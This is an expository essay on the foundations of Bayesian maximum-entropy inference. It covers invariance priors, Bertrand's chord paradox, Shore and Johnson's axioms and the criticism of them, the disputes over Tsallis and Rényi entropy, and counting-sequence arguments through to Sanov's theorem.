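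Whether the reference distribution is proper depends on the size of the symmetry group. A die has finitely many relabellings, and the distribution they leave unchanged is proper, with probability 1/6 for each face. A unit can be rescaled by any factor, however large, so a distribution unchanged by every rescaling must give equal weight to infinitely many ranges and cannot be normalised.

An improper prior can be interpreted as an idealisation. Jaynes conceded that an earthly problem changes if it is moved from St Louis to the Andromeda nebula, or rescaled from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy. Real ignorance covers a limited range, and the formula holds within it. For example, if a length is somewhere between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{21}$ metres, each of the 31 factors of ten gets about 3 per cent of the probability.

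Jaynes preferred to see the improper prior as a "pre-prior", a measure that one needs before maximising entropy and that does not describe anyone's beliefs. The posterior for $\theta$ has a finite total, and so is proper, once there has been at least one success and one failure. After one dissolved sample it is still improper, so the chemist's conclusion is not yet a probability in the strict sense.

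Constraining an expected value, the usual input to the principle, does not always help. If $m$ is $1/\sigma$ and the expected value of $\sigma$ is 1 metre, the exponential solution is proportional to $e^{-\lambda\sigma}/\sigma$, whose integral near zero is still infinite. The entropy then has no maximum, because moving some of the probability to ever smaller sizes can always raise it. Imposing a smallest size gives an answer that depends on the size chosen. The probability that $\sigma$ is below a millimetre is 0.63 with a limit of $10^{-10}$ metres and 0.74 with a limit of $10^{-15}$ metres. For $\theta$, a constraint on the expected value fails in the same way at both ends of the range.

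### More than one group for the same problem

When both the centre $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of some measurements are unknown, Jaynes looked for a prior that stays the same when $\mu$ is shifted by any amount and the measurements are stretched around it. This prior is proportional to $1/\sigma$. If we require invariance only under the change of scale, the prior is $1/\sigma$ times an arbitrary function of $\mu$, so the answer depends on how many symmetries we assume.

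The prior also depends on the choice of transformations. Jaynes rescaled the measurements about their unknown centre. An ordinary change of unit and origin would instead give $\mu' = a\mu + b$ and $\sigma' = a\sigma$. The invariance condition then becomes $f(\mu,\sigma) = a^2 f(a\mu+b,\,a\sigma)$, which makes the prior proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. Both transformations can reasonably be said to leave the problem unchanged for someone who knows nothing about $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

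The choice between $1/\sigma$ and $1/\sigma^2$ matters when data are scarce. For two measurements with normally distributed errors of unknown standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the true centre lies between them is 0.50 with $1/\sigma$ and 0.71 with $1/\sigma^2$. Each measurement is equally likely to fall on either side of the centre, so the two straddle it half the time, which favours $1/\sigma$. But this argument is based on how often the method is right, not on what it means to be ignorant.

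Berger (2025) gave a more extreme example in a conference talk. Someone measures each of $m$ objects twice, with the same unknown error spread $\sigma$. Jeffreys's general rule gives a prior proportional to $1/\sigma^{m+1}$, and so does invariance under ordinary changes of unit and origin. As $m$ grows, the resulting estimate of $\sigma^2$ converges to half its true value. Berger regards Jeffreys's rule as excellent for a single unknown and bad for several.

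Jaynes's main example was a puzzle from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If someone draws a chord of a circle at random, what is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/3 if one end of the chord is fixed and all directions are equally likely, 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to have any value up to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.

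Jaynes argued that every circumstance the question leaves unspecified defines a symmetry. The circle's orientation, size and position are not specified, so the answer should not depend on them. Symmetry under rotation and change of scale gives a probability of $(1/2)^s$, with $s$ undetermined, and symmetry under translation requires $s = 1$. The answer is then 1/2, which Jaynes confirmed by throwing straws at a circle on the floor.

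Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derived all three of Bertrand's answers from the same named symmetries. How the circle can shift depends on how one picks the chord. A long straw thrown at the floor lands independently of the circle, so the circle can move anywhere beneath it. Drory also considered a pointed stick balanced on the edge of the circle and then released. The only shifts that keep the stick on the edge rotate the circle around the point of contact. Invariance under those shifts makes every direction equally likely, and the answer is 1/3. In 700 trials, the stick fell across the circle 363 times and made a long chord in 123 of those times, a proportion of 0.339.

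This refutes the claim that the three symmetries alone settle the question. The method is still useful, and Drory recommends it for finding the right distribution once one knows the procedure. In 1968 Jaynes restricted it to problems whose statement suggests a definite group, and thought meeting this condition was largely a matter of stating problems more completely. Someone told only that a chord was random cannot do that without adding information.

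### The conflict with Bayesian postulates

Seidenfeld argued in 1979 that the invariance rules of Jeffreys and Jaynes are unacceptable to a Bayesian because they conflict with conditioning. Suppose we can measure a hollow cube of unknown size either by holding a ruler to its side or by filling it with water and weighing the water. Each method has errors of a known spread, small compared with the quantity it measures. For the ruler, ignorance means that shifting the side by a fixed amount leaves the problem unchanged, so the prior is uniform in the side. For the scales, the same argument gives a prior that is uniform in the volume, which is a different prior for the same cube.

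Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a factor for each measurement, so the order of the measurements should not affect the result. Under the invariance rule it does, because the first measurement determines the prior. The prior is uniform in the side if the ruler comes first and uniform in the volume if the water comes first. After the same two readings, the odds that the side is close to 2 metres rather than 1 metre are four times as high for the person who began with the water.

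Jaynes treated how the data depend on the unknown quantity as part of what a person knows, so changing the instrument can change the prior. But learning which instrument will be used gives no information about the size of the cube, unless someone chose the instrument with the size in mind. The objection therefore seems sound against any rule that derives an ignorance prior from the planned experiment.

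Improper priors can also lead to the *marginalisation paradox*, described in the 1970s. One statistician uses an improper prior and all the data, and finds that the conclusions about some quantity depend on a single summary of the data. Another sees only that summary, whose probabilities depend only on the quantity in question. No prior would lead the second statistician to the first one's conclusions. This could not happen if the first had used a proper prior. Jaynes blamed careless reasoning about infinite quantities and wanted to work with limits of proper priors. According to *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007), nobody appears to have carried out that analysis. The paper also points out that without a meaningful ignorance prior, maximum entropy cannot count as an "objective" procedure either.

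A similar complaint comes from betting, where Bayesians have long used the threat of sure loss against other statisticians. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some `objective' priors*, found a system of bets that is sure to beat anyone who sets odds by a frequently recommended uninformative prior for covariance matrices, which describe how several quantities vary together.

### Objective and subjective replies

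Many objective Bayesians now look for good default priors instead of a unique description of ignorance, but they differ over what a default should achieve. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) notes that maximum-entropy priors maximise uncertainty before the data arrive, without accounting for how informative the data will be. The widely used *reference priors* maximise what one can expect to learn from the data but leave out the prior uncertainty. The paper proposes a compromise that minimises the total information from the prior and the data. For the cube, a reference prior would still depend on whether one planned to use the ruler or the water, so the search for default priors gives up some of what Jaynes wanted.

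The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a version closer to the original. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2023), he argues that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, fit the evidence, and are otherwise spread as evenly as possible over the basic possibilities. If an experiment has four possible outcomes and the evidence gives the first a probability of 0.1, the other three get 0.3 each. Williamson accepts that an arbitrary list of outcomes would undermine the claim to objectivity, so he takes the list from the possibilities that a person's language can express. Languages evolve to represent the world efficiently, so on this view a vocabulary contains implicit evidence.

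This is a reasonable defence of familiar categories, but Seidenfeld's die is a difficult case for it. A language with terms for the top face and for the three comparisons can express all 14 cases, and without other evidence its speakers would think a six three times as probable as a one. Williamson can reply that people have a great deal of evidence about dice, and that this would override the default. That reply doesn't work for subjects where people have no evidence beyond their language.

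Critics object that maximum entropy updating conflicts with conditioning. Williamson's *Objective bayesianism, bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism* argues that the difference between the two counts against conditioning instead. This position is consistent, but it gives up a rule that most Bayesians regard as fundamental.

Subjective Bayesians do not expect a unique prior. *In Defence of Subjectivity* argues that justifying a prior is essentially not a problem for radical subjectivists, who see a probability as an expression of their own uncertainty, with no uniquely right value. The philosopher Sprenger takes the more moderate view that evidence should inform prior beliefs but usually cannot determine them uniquely.

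Some statisticians outside both camps also doubt that ignorance can be expressed numerically. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) finds no general consensus about which default priors are right, if any are. *Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that formal priors often give excellent answers but warns against calling them objective. It advises anyone who wants to use Bayesian methods to choose a prior based on real scientific knowledge, personal judgement or data.

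A subjective Bayesian can still minimise relative entropy, because the player's reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 need not be derived from a theory of ignorance. But a newcomer to the game must then form an opinion before the rule can revise it, and two newcomers with the same information may form different opinions, which Jaynes had hoped to rule out.

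## The argument from consistency axioms

Even when the reference distribution and the constraints are fixed, we still need a reason to minimise relative entropy rather than some other measure of how far beliefs have moved. Shannon's conditions do not supply one, because they concern how to measure uncertainty, not how to revise beliefs.

In 1980 the American researchers John Shore and Rodney Johnson set conditions for the updating method itself, which takes a prior and some information and returns a new distribution. Their guiding idea was that if one can solve a problem in two ways, both should give the same answer. According to Pressé and colleagues, they wanted a derivation that depended neither on Shannon's entropy nor on subjective considerations. Entropy appears only at the end of such an argument, as the function that an acceptable method has to use. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating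 Probabilities*, conclude that entropy then needs no interpretation, since it is enough to know how to use it.

### The four axioms

Write $q \circ I$ for the distribution that a method returns when the prior is $q$ and the new information is $I$.

*Uniqueness* means that $q \circ I$ is a single distribution. Suppose that the player with the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) learns that a score of 1 has probability 0.3. Minimising the sum of absolute changes does not determine how to divide the spare 0.2 between scores of 2 and 3, because every division gives a total change of 0.4. Minimum relative entropy gives one answer, (0.3, 0.42, 0.28).

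*Invariance* concerns a change of coordinates, $\Gamma$, such as describing a cube by its volume instead of its side:

$$(\Gamma q)\circ(\Gamma I) = \Gamma(q \circ I).$$

One person can convert the prior and the information about a cube from side lengths to volumes and then update. Another can update using side lengths and then convert the result to volumes. Both must reach the same distribution. When there are finitely many outcomes, the change of coordinates $\Gamma$ can only relabel them.

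*System independence* applies when the prior treats two systems as independent and each piece of information concerns only one of them:

$$(q_1 q_2)\circ(I_1 \wedge I_2) = (q_1 \circ I_1)(q_2 \circ I_2).$$

The physicist John Skilling illustrated the idea with kangaroos, some of them left-handed and some of them blue-eyed. Suppose that a naturalist starts with all four combinations of handedness and eye colour equally probable, and then learns that a third of kangaroos are left-handed and a third have blue eyes. Each fact on its own gives a probability of 1/3. The axiom therefore requires a probability of 1/9 that the next kangaroo has both traits. Several rules that look reasonable give other answers:

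| Rule | Left-handed and blue-eyed | Blue eyes, if left-handed | Blue eyes, if right-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least sum of squares | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Greatest entropy | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Greatest sum of square roots | 0.122 | 0.365 | 0.317 |
| Greatest sum of logarithms | 0.130 | 0.390 | 0.305 |

Every rule except entropy leads the naturalist to infer that handedness and eye colour are correlated, although neither report connects them. These rules disagree about whether left-handed kangaroos are more or less likely to have blue eyes than right-handed ones.

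*Subset independence* concerns groups of outcomes within one system. Let $I_c$ be information about the proportions within cell $c$, and let $M$ be information about the total probabilities of the cells. For every cell,

$$\big(q \circ (I_1 \wedge I_2 \wedge \dots \wedge M)\big)_{\cdot|c} = q_{\cdot|c} \circ I_c .$$

For example, suppose that the even throws of a die have an average score of 5. Given an even throw, minimum relative entropy assigns probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 to two, four and six. These probabilities should be the same whether half or nine-tenths of all throws are even.

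Minimising the sum of the squared changes, $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$, violates this axiom. In the weather example, where a forecast raises the probability of wet weather from 0.5 to 0.8, this method adds 0.15 to the probability of rain and 0.15 to that of snow, giving 0.483 and 0.317. Rain was twice as probable as snow and becomes about one and a half times as probable, although the forecast gave no information about the kind of wet weather.

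*Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* objects that subset independence implicitly uses Bayes's rule. If $M$ gives one cell probability 1 and there is no other information, the axiom amounts to conditioning, so someone who doubts Bayes's rule will doubt the axiom too.

### How the axioms lead to a logarithm

Shore and Johnson assumed that the method minimises some function $F(p, q)$ over the distributions that meet the constraints. The axioms then narrow down $F$ in stages. This outline follows the simplified version by Pressé and colleagues.

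When a small amount of probability moves between two outcomes in the same cell, subset independence implies that the probabilities in other cells cannot affect whether the move is an improvement. $F$ can therefore be replaced by a sum with a separate term for each outcome, $\sum_i f(p_i, q_i)$, without changing any of the method's answers.

For densities, invariance restricts $f$ further. A change of coordinates alters $p$ and $q$ but not their ratio $r = p/q$, so $F$ must have the form $\int p\,h(r)\,dx$ for some function $h$, apart from terms that do not affect the answer.

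System independence determines $h$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ equal to the usual combination of multipliers gives

$$g(r) = c + \lambda a(x), \qquad \text{where } g(r) = h(r) + r\,h'(r),$$

and $a(x)$ is the quantity with a fixed expected value. Now take two systems with separate constraints. By the axiom, the solution for the pair is the product of the separate solutions, so its ratio to the prior is $r_1 r_2$, and

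$$g(r_1 r_2) = c + \lambda_1 a_1(x_1) + \lambda_2 a_2(x_2).$$

The right-hand side is one function of $x_1$ plus another of $x_2$. So $g$ must turn a product into a sum, and among smooth functions only the logarithm, multiplied by a constant and with a constant added, does so. If $g(r) = A\ln r + B$, integrating gives

$$h(r) = A \ln r + (B - A) + \frac{C}{r}.$$

The terms $B - A$ and $C/r$ contribute only constants to $F$, because $p$ integrates to 1 and $p \cdot C/r = Cq$. The remaining term is $A\int p\ln(p/q)\,dx$, and $A$ must be positive for $F$ to have a minimum. Minimising relative entropy is therefore the only method of this kind that satisfies the axioms.

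### The correction of 1983

The step from separate terms to the ratio $p/q$ relies on stretching a continuous variable. Outcomes in a finite list can only be relabelled, so the step does not apply to them. In 1983 Shore and Johnson published a correction that added an axiom for the discrete case, requiring the method to return the prior if the prior already satisfies the new information.

One can see the need for the extra axiom by minimising

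$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i^{\,a}}$$

for some fixed number $a$. This method has a unique answer, ignores labels, and satisfies both independence axioms whatever the value of $a$. With $a = 1$ it is minimum relative entropy, but with $a = 0$ it ignores the prior and maximises plain entropy. A player with the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) who hears that the expected score is 1.7 has learned nothing new, yet the method with $a = 0$ changes the probabilities to (0.495, 0.310, 0.195). With $a = 2$ the method counts the prior twice, and even with no information at all it would move the player to (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). Only $a = 1$ leaves the player's beliefs alone.

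This axiom is hard to dispute for anyone who wants a rule for revising beliefs. When the prior is uniform, it requires someone without information to assign uniform probabilities, which later authors call *maximality*. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) notes that Shore and Johnson introduced this requirement only implicitly.

### Three related derivations

Skilling published a derivation in 1988 with axioms modelled on Shore and Johnson's, but for a different purpose. According to Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, Skilling wanted a method for determining any positive quantity that adds up over regions, such as the brightness of an image. The method assumes that all candidates can be ranked transitively by preference, and that a single ranking function works for every problem. Cases with known answers then eliminate the functions that give wrong ones. When the method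 produced poor images, many people lost confidence in entropy methods generally. Caticha thinks they confused the choice of application with the merit of the argument, and has applied Skilling's strategy to updating probabilities.

These proofs rely heavily on the assumption that there is a function to minimise. According to Pressé and colleagues, the mathematician Imre Csiszár thought it a shortcoming of Shore and Johnson's argument that it began by assuming a variational principle, a rule that selects whatever makes some quantity greatest or least. In 1991 he tried to do without this assumption. His postulates concern how a selection rule behaves when constraints are linear, and he derives the existence of a function to minimise from them. Different sets of postulates lead to different families of functions. One family contains the sum of squared differences, which is the basis of the statistical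 method of least squares, and relative entropy needs its own set of postulates.

Paris and Vencovská's 1990 derivation also does not assume a function to minimise. They considered a reasoner who knows a finite set of linear constraints on the probabilities of sentences, and asked which single probability function the reasoner should adopt. Their conditions include *renaming* (relabelling the basic possibilities changes nothing else), *irrelevant information* (learning facts about an unrelated subject does not change the probabilities for this one) and *obstinacy* (learning something one already believes has no effect). They also required two sentences to be independent in a simple case where the reasoner's knowledge does not link them. Together, the conditions lead to maximum entropy. The result covers only finite problems and starts from ignorance instead of an arbitrary prior.

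### Uffink's criticism

Karbelkar found in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference* (1986) that the consistency conditions allow a wider class of functions than Shore and Johnson supposed. Jos Uffink argued in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995) that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions.

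The problematic axiom is system independence. Shore and Johnson described it as the requirement that treating independent systems separately or together should give the same result. But their proof uses the stronger claim that the joint distribution must be a product whenever the prior is a product and the new information does not connect the systems. Caticha and Giffin describe this as the difference between systems we *believe* to be independent and systems we *know* to be independent.

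If the naturalist knows that handedness and eye colour are independent, this knowledge is itself a constraint. The search should then cover only product distributions, and consistency requires no more than that the best product should combine the best answers for the two traits. Many rules pass this test. Take the family of functions

$$F_\eta(p, q) = \frac{1}{\eta(\eta+1)}\left[\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)^{\eta} - 1\right],$$

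where $\eta$ is a fixed number. For a product of two distributions, the sum in the brackets factors into a sum for one system multiplied by a sum for the other. One can therefore find the best distribution for each system without considering the other. As $\eta$ approaches 0, the function becomes $D(p\|q)$, and as it approaches −1, it becomes $D(q\|p)$. All four rules in the kangaroo table belong to the family, with $\eta$ equal to 1, 0, −1/2 and −1.

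With a uniform prior, these functions lead to the same choices as two well-known rivals of Shannon's entropy. With $s = \eta + 1$, they are

$$R_s(p) = \frac{1}{1-s}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\,s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_s(p) = \frac{1}{s-1}\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^{\,s}\Big).$$

Alfréd Rényi introduced $R_s$ in 1961, and Constantino Tsallis proposed $T_s$ as a basis for statistical mechanics in 1988. Both become Shannon's entropy as $s$ approaches 1. For any given $s$, each is an increasing function of the other, so maximising either gives the same probabilities.

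Uffink's objection is correct about the word "consistency". A naturalist who uses the square-root rule on the kangaroos gets the same answer every time and breaks no law of probability. The naturalist can instead be criticised for believing in a link between handedness and eye colour without evidence, but someone could reply that the absence of evidence for a link is not evidence that the traits are independent.

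The reply is weaker when the question is about the next kangaroo, because the naturalist must then give a single probability whether or not the traits are linked. Suppose the naturalist's distribution for the true share of left-handed, blue-eyed kangaroos is symmetric about 1/9. The probability that the next kangaroo has both traits is then 1/9, which does not imply certainty that the traits are unrelated. But the symmetry is an assumption too. The share could be anything from 0 to 1/3, and a naturalist who thought all these values equally likely would answer 1/6.

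### What happens when nobody knows the systems are independent

The rival rules pass the weaker test only because the search is limited to product distributions. That limit is unjustified if nobody knows whether the systems are independent, and without it the rules can violate Paris and Vencovská's condition about irrelevant information.

Suppose that scores of 1, 2 and 3 start out equally probable, and we learn that the expected score is 2.5. The sum-of-squares rule gives them probabilities of 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583. We then learn that a coin lands heads nine times in ten. If we apply the same rule to the six combinations of score and coin, the probabilities of the scores change to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a score of 3 becomes certain if the coin lands tails. The square-root rule never gives an open possibility zero probability, but it also changes the probabilities of the scores, though by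 less. The probability of a 2, for example, falls from 0.243 to 0.240. Maximum entropy leaves the three probabilities at 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, whatever we learn about the coin.

This objection to the two rules seems better than the one about correlations. A person could defend an unexplained correlation as a guess about something unknown, but it is much harder to defend changing an opinion about the score because of news about a coin. The objection still depends on a principle about relevance, and a rule can break that principle without contradicting itself.

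### Caticha and Giffin's reply

Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker axiom and try to recover relative entropy from it. They first prove that, for identical independent systems, every acceptable function belongs to the family $F_\eta$, as Karbelkar had conjectured. They then ask whether $\eta$ could differ from case to case.

They reject the idea that $\eta$ belongs to the person making the inference, because people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusions. So it must belong to the system. If a system on Earth has the parameter $\eta_1$ and an independent one in a distant galaxy has $\eta_2$, an inference about the pair still needs a single value of $\eta$. By the previous result, a joint inference with that value is equivalent to separate inferences that use the same value. The joint and separate answers therefore agree only if $\eta_1 = \eta_2$. Every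 system on Earth that is independent of the distant one must also share its value, even if the systems on Earth are correlated with each other, so on this argument $\eta$ is a universal constant.

Consistency does not determine the constant $\eta$, so Caticha and Giffin turn to experiment. Jaynes had shown that statistical mechanics follows from inference with $\eta = 0$, and statistical mechanics succeeds for all physical, chemical and biological systems at or near thermal equilibrium. Caticha and Giffin therefore conclude that $\eta = 0$ everywhere.

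The reply needs at least two substantive assumptions. One is that a single function must rank the candidates in every problem. Someone who uses different values of $\eta$ for two independent systems could calculate each distribution separately and multiply them. The result would be a valid joint distribution, but no member of the family would select it in a single step. Caticha and Giffin regard this as a failure because they want a universally applicable method, but someone with more modest aims could accept it.

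The other assumption is that success in physics reveals the right value of $\eta$ for beliefs about any subject. An experiment tests the value only together with the choice of constraint. For example, the rule with $\eta = 1$ also gives Gibbs's canonical distribution if we fix the expected value of $e^{-E/kT}$ instead of the expected energy. This constraint is contrived, and energy is a far more natural quantity to measure, which gives physicists a good reason to prefer $\eta = 0$. But that reason comes from outside the axioms, and we would also need some reason to think that the physics of heat is relevant to beliefs about other subjects, such as kangaroos.

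Caticha later replaced the appeal to physics with an argument about a large number of identical independent systems. The laws of large numbers determine the answer for such a collection without using entropy, and only the member of the family with $\eta = 0$ agrees with it. This argument needs no experiment, but it depends on interpreting an expected value as an average over a large collection. Caticha acknowledges that such reasoning is much less compelling for events that happen once.

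### The dispute over Tsallis's entropy

The issue matters in physics because the two kinds of entropy predict different distributions. With a fixed expected energy, maximising Shannon's entropy gives each state a probability that falls exponentially with its energy. Maximising Tsallis's entropy with $s$ below 1 gives a probability that falls as a power of the energy, so very high energies are much less rare. Physicists have used these power-law distributions for systems whose parts are strongly correlated, including atoms trapped in lattices of light.

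Physicists have disagreed about what Shore and Johnson's theorem means. *Renyi Thermostatistics and Self-Organization* presents it as a foundation for Rényi's entropy, with Shannon's as a special case. *Some remarks on Rényi relative entropy in a thermostatistical framework* concludes instead that Rényi's relative entropy has no axiomatic basis, because it cannot be written in the form $\sum_i p_i h(p_i/q_i)$. This conclusion is mistaken, because Rényi's relative entropy is a constant times the logarithm of a sum that does have this form, and taking the logarithm does not change which distribution is best.

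In 2013 Steve Pressé and others argued that entropies such as Tsallis's introduce biases that the data do not warrant. Tsallis replied in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms* (2014), and Pressé's group answered in 2015. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) traces the disagreement to the axiom of system independence. Pressé's group took the axiom to require a product distribution, and Tsallis questioned whether that suits strongly correlated systems. *Generalized molecular chaos hypothesis and H-theorem* (2009) had already called the axiom physically inappropriate for the systems that Tsallis's theory describes.

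The two sides are partly talking about different things. System independence applies when the prior and the information give no link between the parts of a system, whether or not the parts are in fact independent. In a footnote to their review, Pressé and colleagues say that correlations in the model should come from correlations in the data. If the naturalist finds that 15 per cent of kangaroos have both traits, this figure becomes a constraint, and maximum entropy reproduces the correlation. Without that figure, Tsallis's entropy would still produce a correlation, whose size depends on $s$. Someone has to choose $s$, and the data that would justify the choice could be used as a constraint instead.

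Tsallis's supporters have a stronger case when they use $s$ to summarise physical knowledge that is hard to state as a constraint. If one value of $s$ described many experiments on the same kind of system, it would be useful for prediction. This would support a physical theory about such systems, but it would not show that someone without that knowledge should use the same rule.

Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel analysed the axioms again in *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019). They found that the axioms as Shore and Johnson worded them allow every increasing function of

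$$\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,s}\Big)^{1/(1-s)} .$$

The value of $s$ determines the correlations in the resulting distribution, and separate systems are uncorrelated only when $s = 1$. Adding *strong system independence*, which requires separate systems to have independent distributions, therefore leaves only Shannon's entropy and functions that rank distributions in the same order. Uffink was therefore right to criticise the wording, but Shore and Johnson's conclusion does follow from the axiom they actually used.

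### Recent results on what singles out Shannon's form

Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, advise scientists on when to abandon Shannon's entropy. Their axioms include uniqueness, invariance to the order of the outcomes, subset independence, maximality, and either the weak or the strong version of system independence. They report that the strong version allows only Shannon's entropy, and that the weak version allows only the family indexed by $s$.

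The way a system's number of states grows with its size gives a practical test of whether Shannon's entropy suits it. The effective number of states is $e^{H}$, which is 6 for a fair die and about 5.02 for the die with an average of 4.5. Two independent dice of the second kind have 5.02² effective states, or about 25, and $N$ of them have $5.02^N$. Ferro and colleagues argue that strong system independence forces this exponential growth, so Shannon's entropy is inadequate for systems whose number of states grows more slowly or more quickly.

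This test doesn't establish that the rule of inference has to change. Consider a row of $N$ coins in which every coin after the first tail must also show tails. Only $N + 1$ arrangements are possible, rather than $2^N$, and maximum entropy over them gives each one probability $1/(N+1)$. System independence does not apply, because the coins are not independent in the prior. When the number of possible arrangements grows this slowly with $N$, the parts of the system are connected, and the outcome space or the constraints can express the connection.

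In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) start from the requirement that an inference give the same answer however the problem is presented. They work with positive quantities that need not add up to 1, such as the number of people in each room of a building. Information about one floor should not affect conclusions about another. If the information concerns only floor totals, inferring those totals directly should give the same result as inferring the number of people in each room and adding them up. When nothing else is known, how people divide among the rooms of a floor should not depend on the floor's total.

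They prove that these conditions, with some technical assumptions about continuity, are equivalent to minimising an *f-divergence*, a function of the form

$$\sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

with $f$ strictly convex. This is a very large class, and relative entropy is the member with $f = -\ln$. A further condition, that sharper information about a floor's total should not change conclusions about the proportions within it, reduces the class to the family $F_\eta$. Their theorem therefore reaches the same place as Karbelkar and Uffink by another route.

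Deriving relative entropy requires another axiom, about reweighting. In the example, each room has a rent per occupant, and the information gives the total rent for a floor. Trésor and colleagues say informally that changing the total rent should not change the inferred ratios between rooms. Minimum relative entropy itself violates this condition if the condition is read literally, since changing a die's expected score from 3.5 to 4.5 changes the ratios between the probabilities of its faces. The formal axiom is more permissive. It allows the reference distribution to depend on the weights, but requires the answers for different sets of weights to agree on problems that involve several sets.

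Trésor and colleagues claim that this closes the gap Uffink found. It does so by adding a requirement, and they note that none of Shore and Johnson's axioms controls reweighting. The new axiom is harder to judge by intuition than the kangaroo example. Anyone who finds it unconvincing can still choose any member of the family $F_\eta$, and needs the strong form of system independence, or something like the condition about irrelevant information, to argue for $\eta = 0$.

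## The argument from counting sequences

The axioms allow a whole family of rules unless one accepts a strong principle about systems that no information connects. Counting offers another way to choose among the rules. One lists every sequence of die throws that could have produced a reported average and looks at what most of those sequences have in common.

Of the 1,296 possible sequences of four throws of a die, 80 total 18, an average of 4.5 per throw. Four of the 80 consist of three fives and a three, because the three can come in any of four places. Another 24 consist of a three, a four, a five and a six, because four different scores can come in 24 orders. Someone who knew only the total, and who thought the 80 sequences equally likely, should think the second set of scores six times as probable as the first.

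### The multinomial count

Suppose that there are $N$ throws and $n$ possible outcomes, and that outcome $i$ makes up a fraction $f_i$ of the throws. The number of sequences with these frequencies is the multinomial coefficient

$$W = \frac{N!}{(Nf_1)!\,(Nf_2)!\cdots(Nf_n)!} .$$

For large $M$, Stirling's approximation gives $\ln M! \approx M\ln M - M$. Applying it to each factorial makes most of the terms cancel and leaves

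$$\frac{1}{N}\ln W \;\approx\; -\sum_i f_i \ln f_i = H(f) .$$

The counting argument leads to Shannon's formula without imposing any conditions on how to measure uncertainty. Jaynes pointed out in 1968 that maximising entropy is the same mathematical problem as finding the frequencies that meet the constraints and can arise in the most ways.

If two sets of frequencies have entropies $H$ and $H'$, the first can arise in roughly $\exp\{N(H - H')\}$ times as many ways as the second in a sequence of length $N$. Even a small difference in entropy therefore gives a large ratio when the sequence is long. For an average of 4.5, the sum-of-squares rule gives probabilities that rise in a straight line and have an entropy of 1.5953, compared with the maximum of 1.6136. Over 100 throws, the maximum-entropy frequencies can arise in about six times as many ways as the straight-line ones, and over 1,000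 throws in about $e^{18.3}$, or $9 \times 10^7$, times as many.

Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, stress that the argument does not involve chance, since it only counts possibilities. Earlier proofs had passed over the fact that whole numbers of throws often cannot meet a constraint exactly. If two frequencies must add up to 1/137, for example, the number of throws has to be a multiple of 137. Rounding the maximum-entropy probabilities for the die to 1,000 throws gives 55 ones, 79 twos, 114 threes, 165 fours, 240 fives and 347 sixes, whose average is 4.497 rather than 4.5. Oikonomou and Grünwald therefore allow a small tolerance in the constraints, and calculate how many throws are enough for a chosen share of the sequences to lie within a chosen distance of the maximum.

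### How closely the sequences cluster

Jaynes (1979), in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, showed that most sequences that meet the constraints have frequencies close to the most numerous ones, which would otherwise be a poor guide. If $\Delta H$ is the amount by which the entropy of a sequence's frequencies falls short of the maximum, then $2N\Delta H$ approximately follows a *chi-squared distribution* among these sequences. This is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables. The number of variables, called the degrees of freedom, is $n - m - 1$ for $n$ outcomes and $m$ constraints.

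To see why, let $p$ be the maximum-entropy distribution. For frequencies $f$ that meet the constraints, the Pythagorean equation for relative entropy gives $\Delta H = D(f\|p)$ exactly. When $f$ is close to $p$,

$$D(f\|p) \approx \frac12\sum_i \frac{(f_i - p_i)^2}{p_i} .$$

The number of sequences therefore falls off as $\exp\{-\tfrac{N}{2}\sum_i (f_i-p_i)^2/p_i\}$, like a normal distribution. The six frequencies of a die with a known average must satisfy two equations, so they can vary in four independent directions. $2N\Delta H$ is therefore a sum of four squared normal variables.

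Such a sum is below 9.49 in 95 per cent of cases. For $N = 1000$, 95 per cent of the admissible sequences therefore have an entropy within 9.49/2000, or 0.0047, of the maximum, which means between 1.609 and 1.614. The individual frequencies vary more than this may suggest, because entropy changes slowly near its maximum. The number of sixes has a standard deviation of about 10, so 95 per cent of the sequences contain between about 327 and 368 of them. With a million throws, the 95-per-cent range for the entropy would be a thousand times narrower.

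### Sequences that are not equally likely

Equal weighting of sequences corresponds to a uniform reference distribution. If each throw instead gives outcome $i$ with probability $q_i$, independently of the others, then every sequence with frequencies $f$ has the probability $\prod_i q_i^{Nf_i}$. Multiplying this by $W$ gives the probability of observing those frequencies:

$$\exp\Big\{N H(f) + N\sum_i f_i\ln q_i\Big\} = \exp\{-N\,D(f\|q)\},$$

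apart from factors that change much more slowly with $N$. This is the core of *Sanov's theorem*, according to which the probability that the frequencies fall in a given set shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the least relative entropy from $q$ in that set. Given that the frequencies meet some constraints, they are therefore almost certainly close to the distribution that minimises relative entropy.

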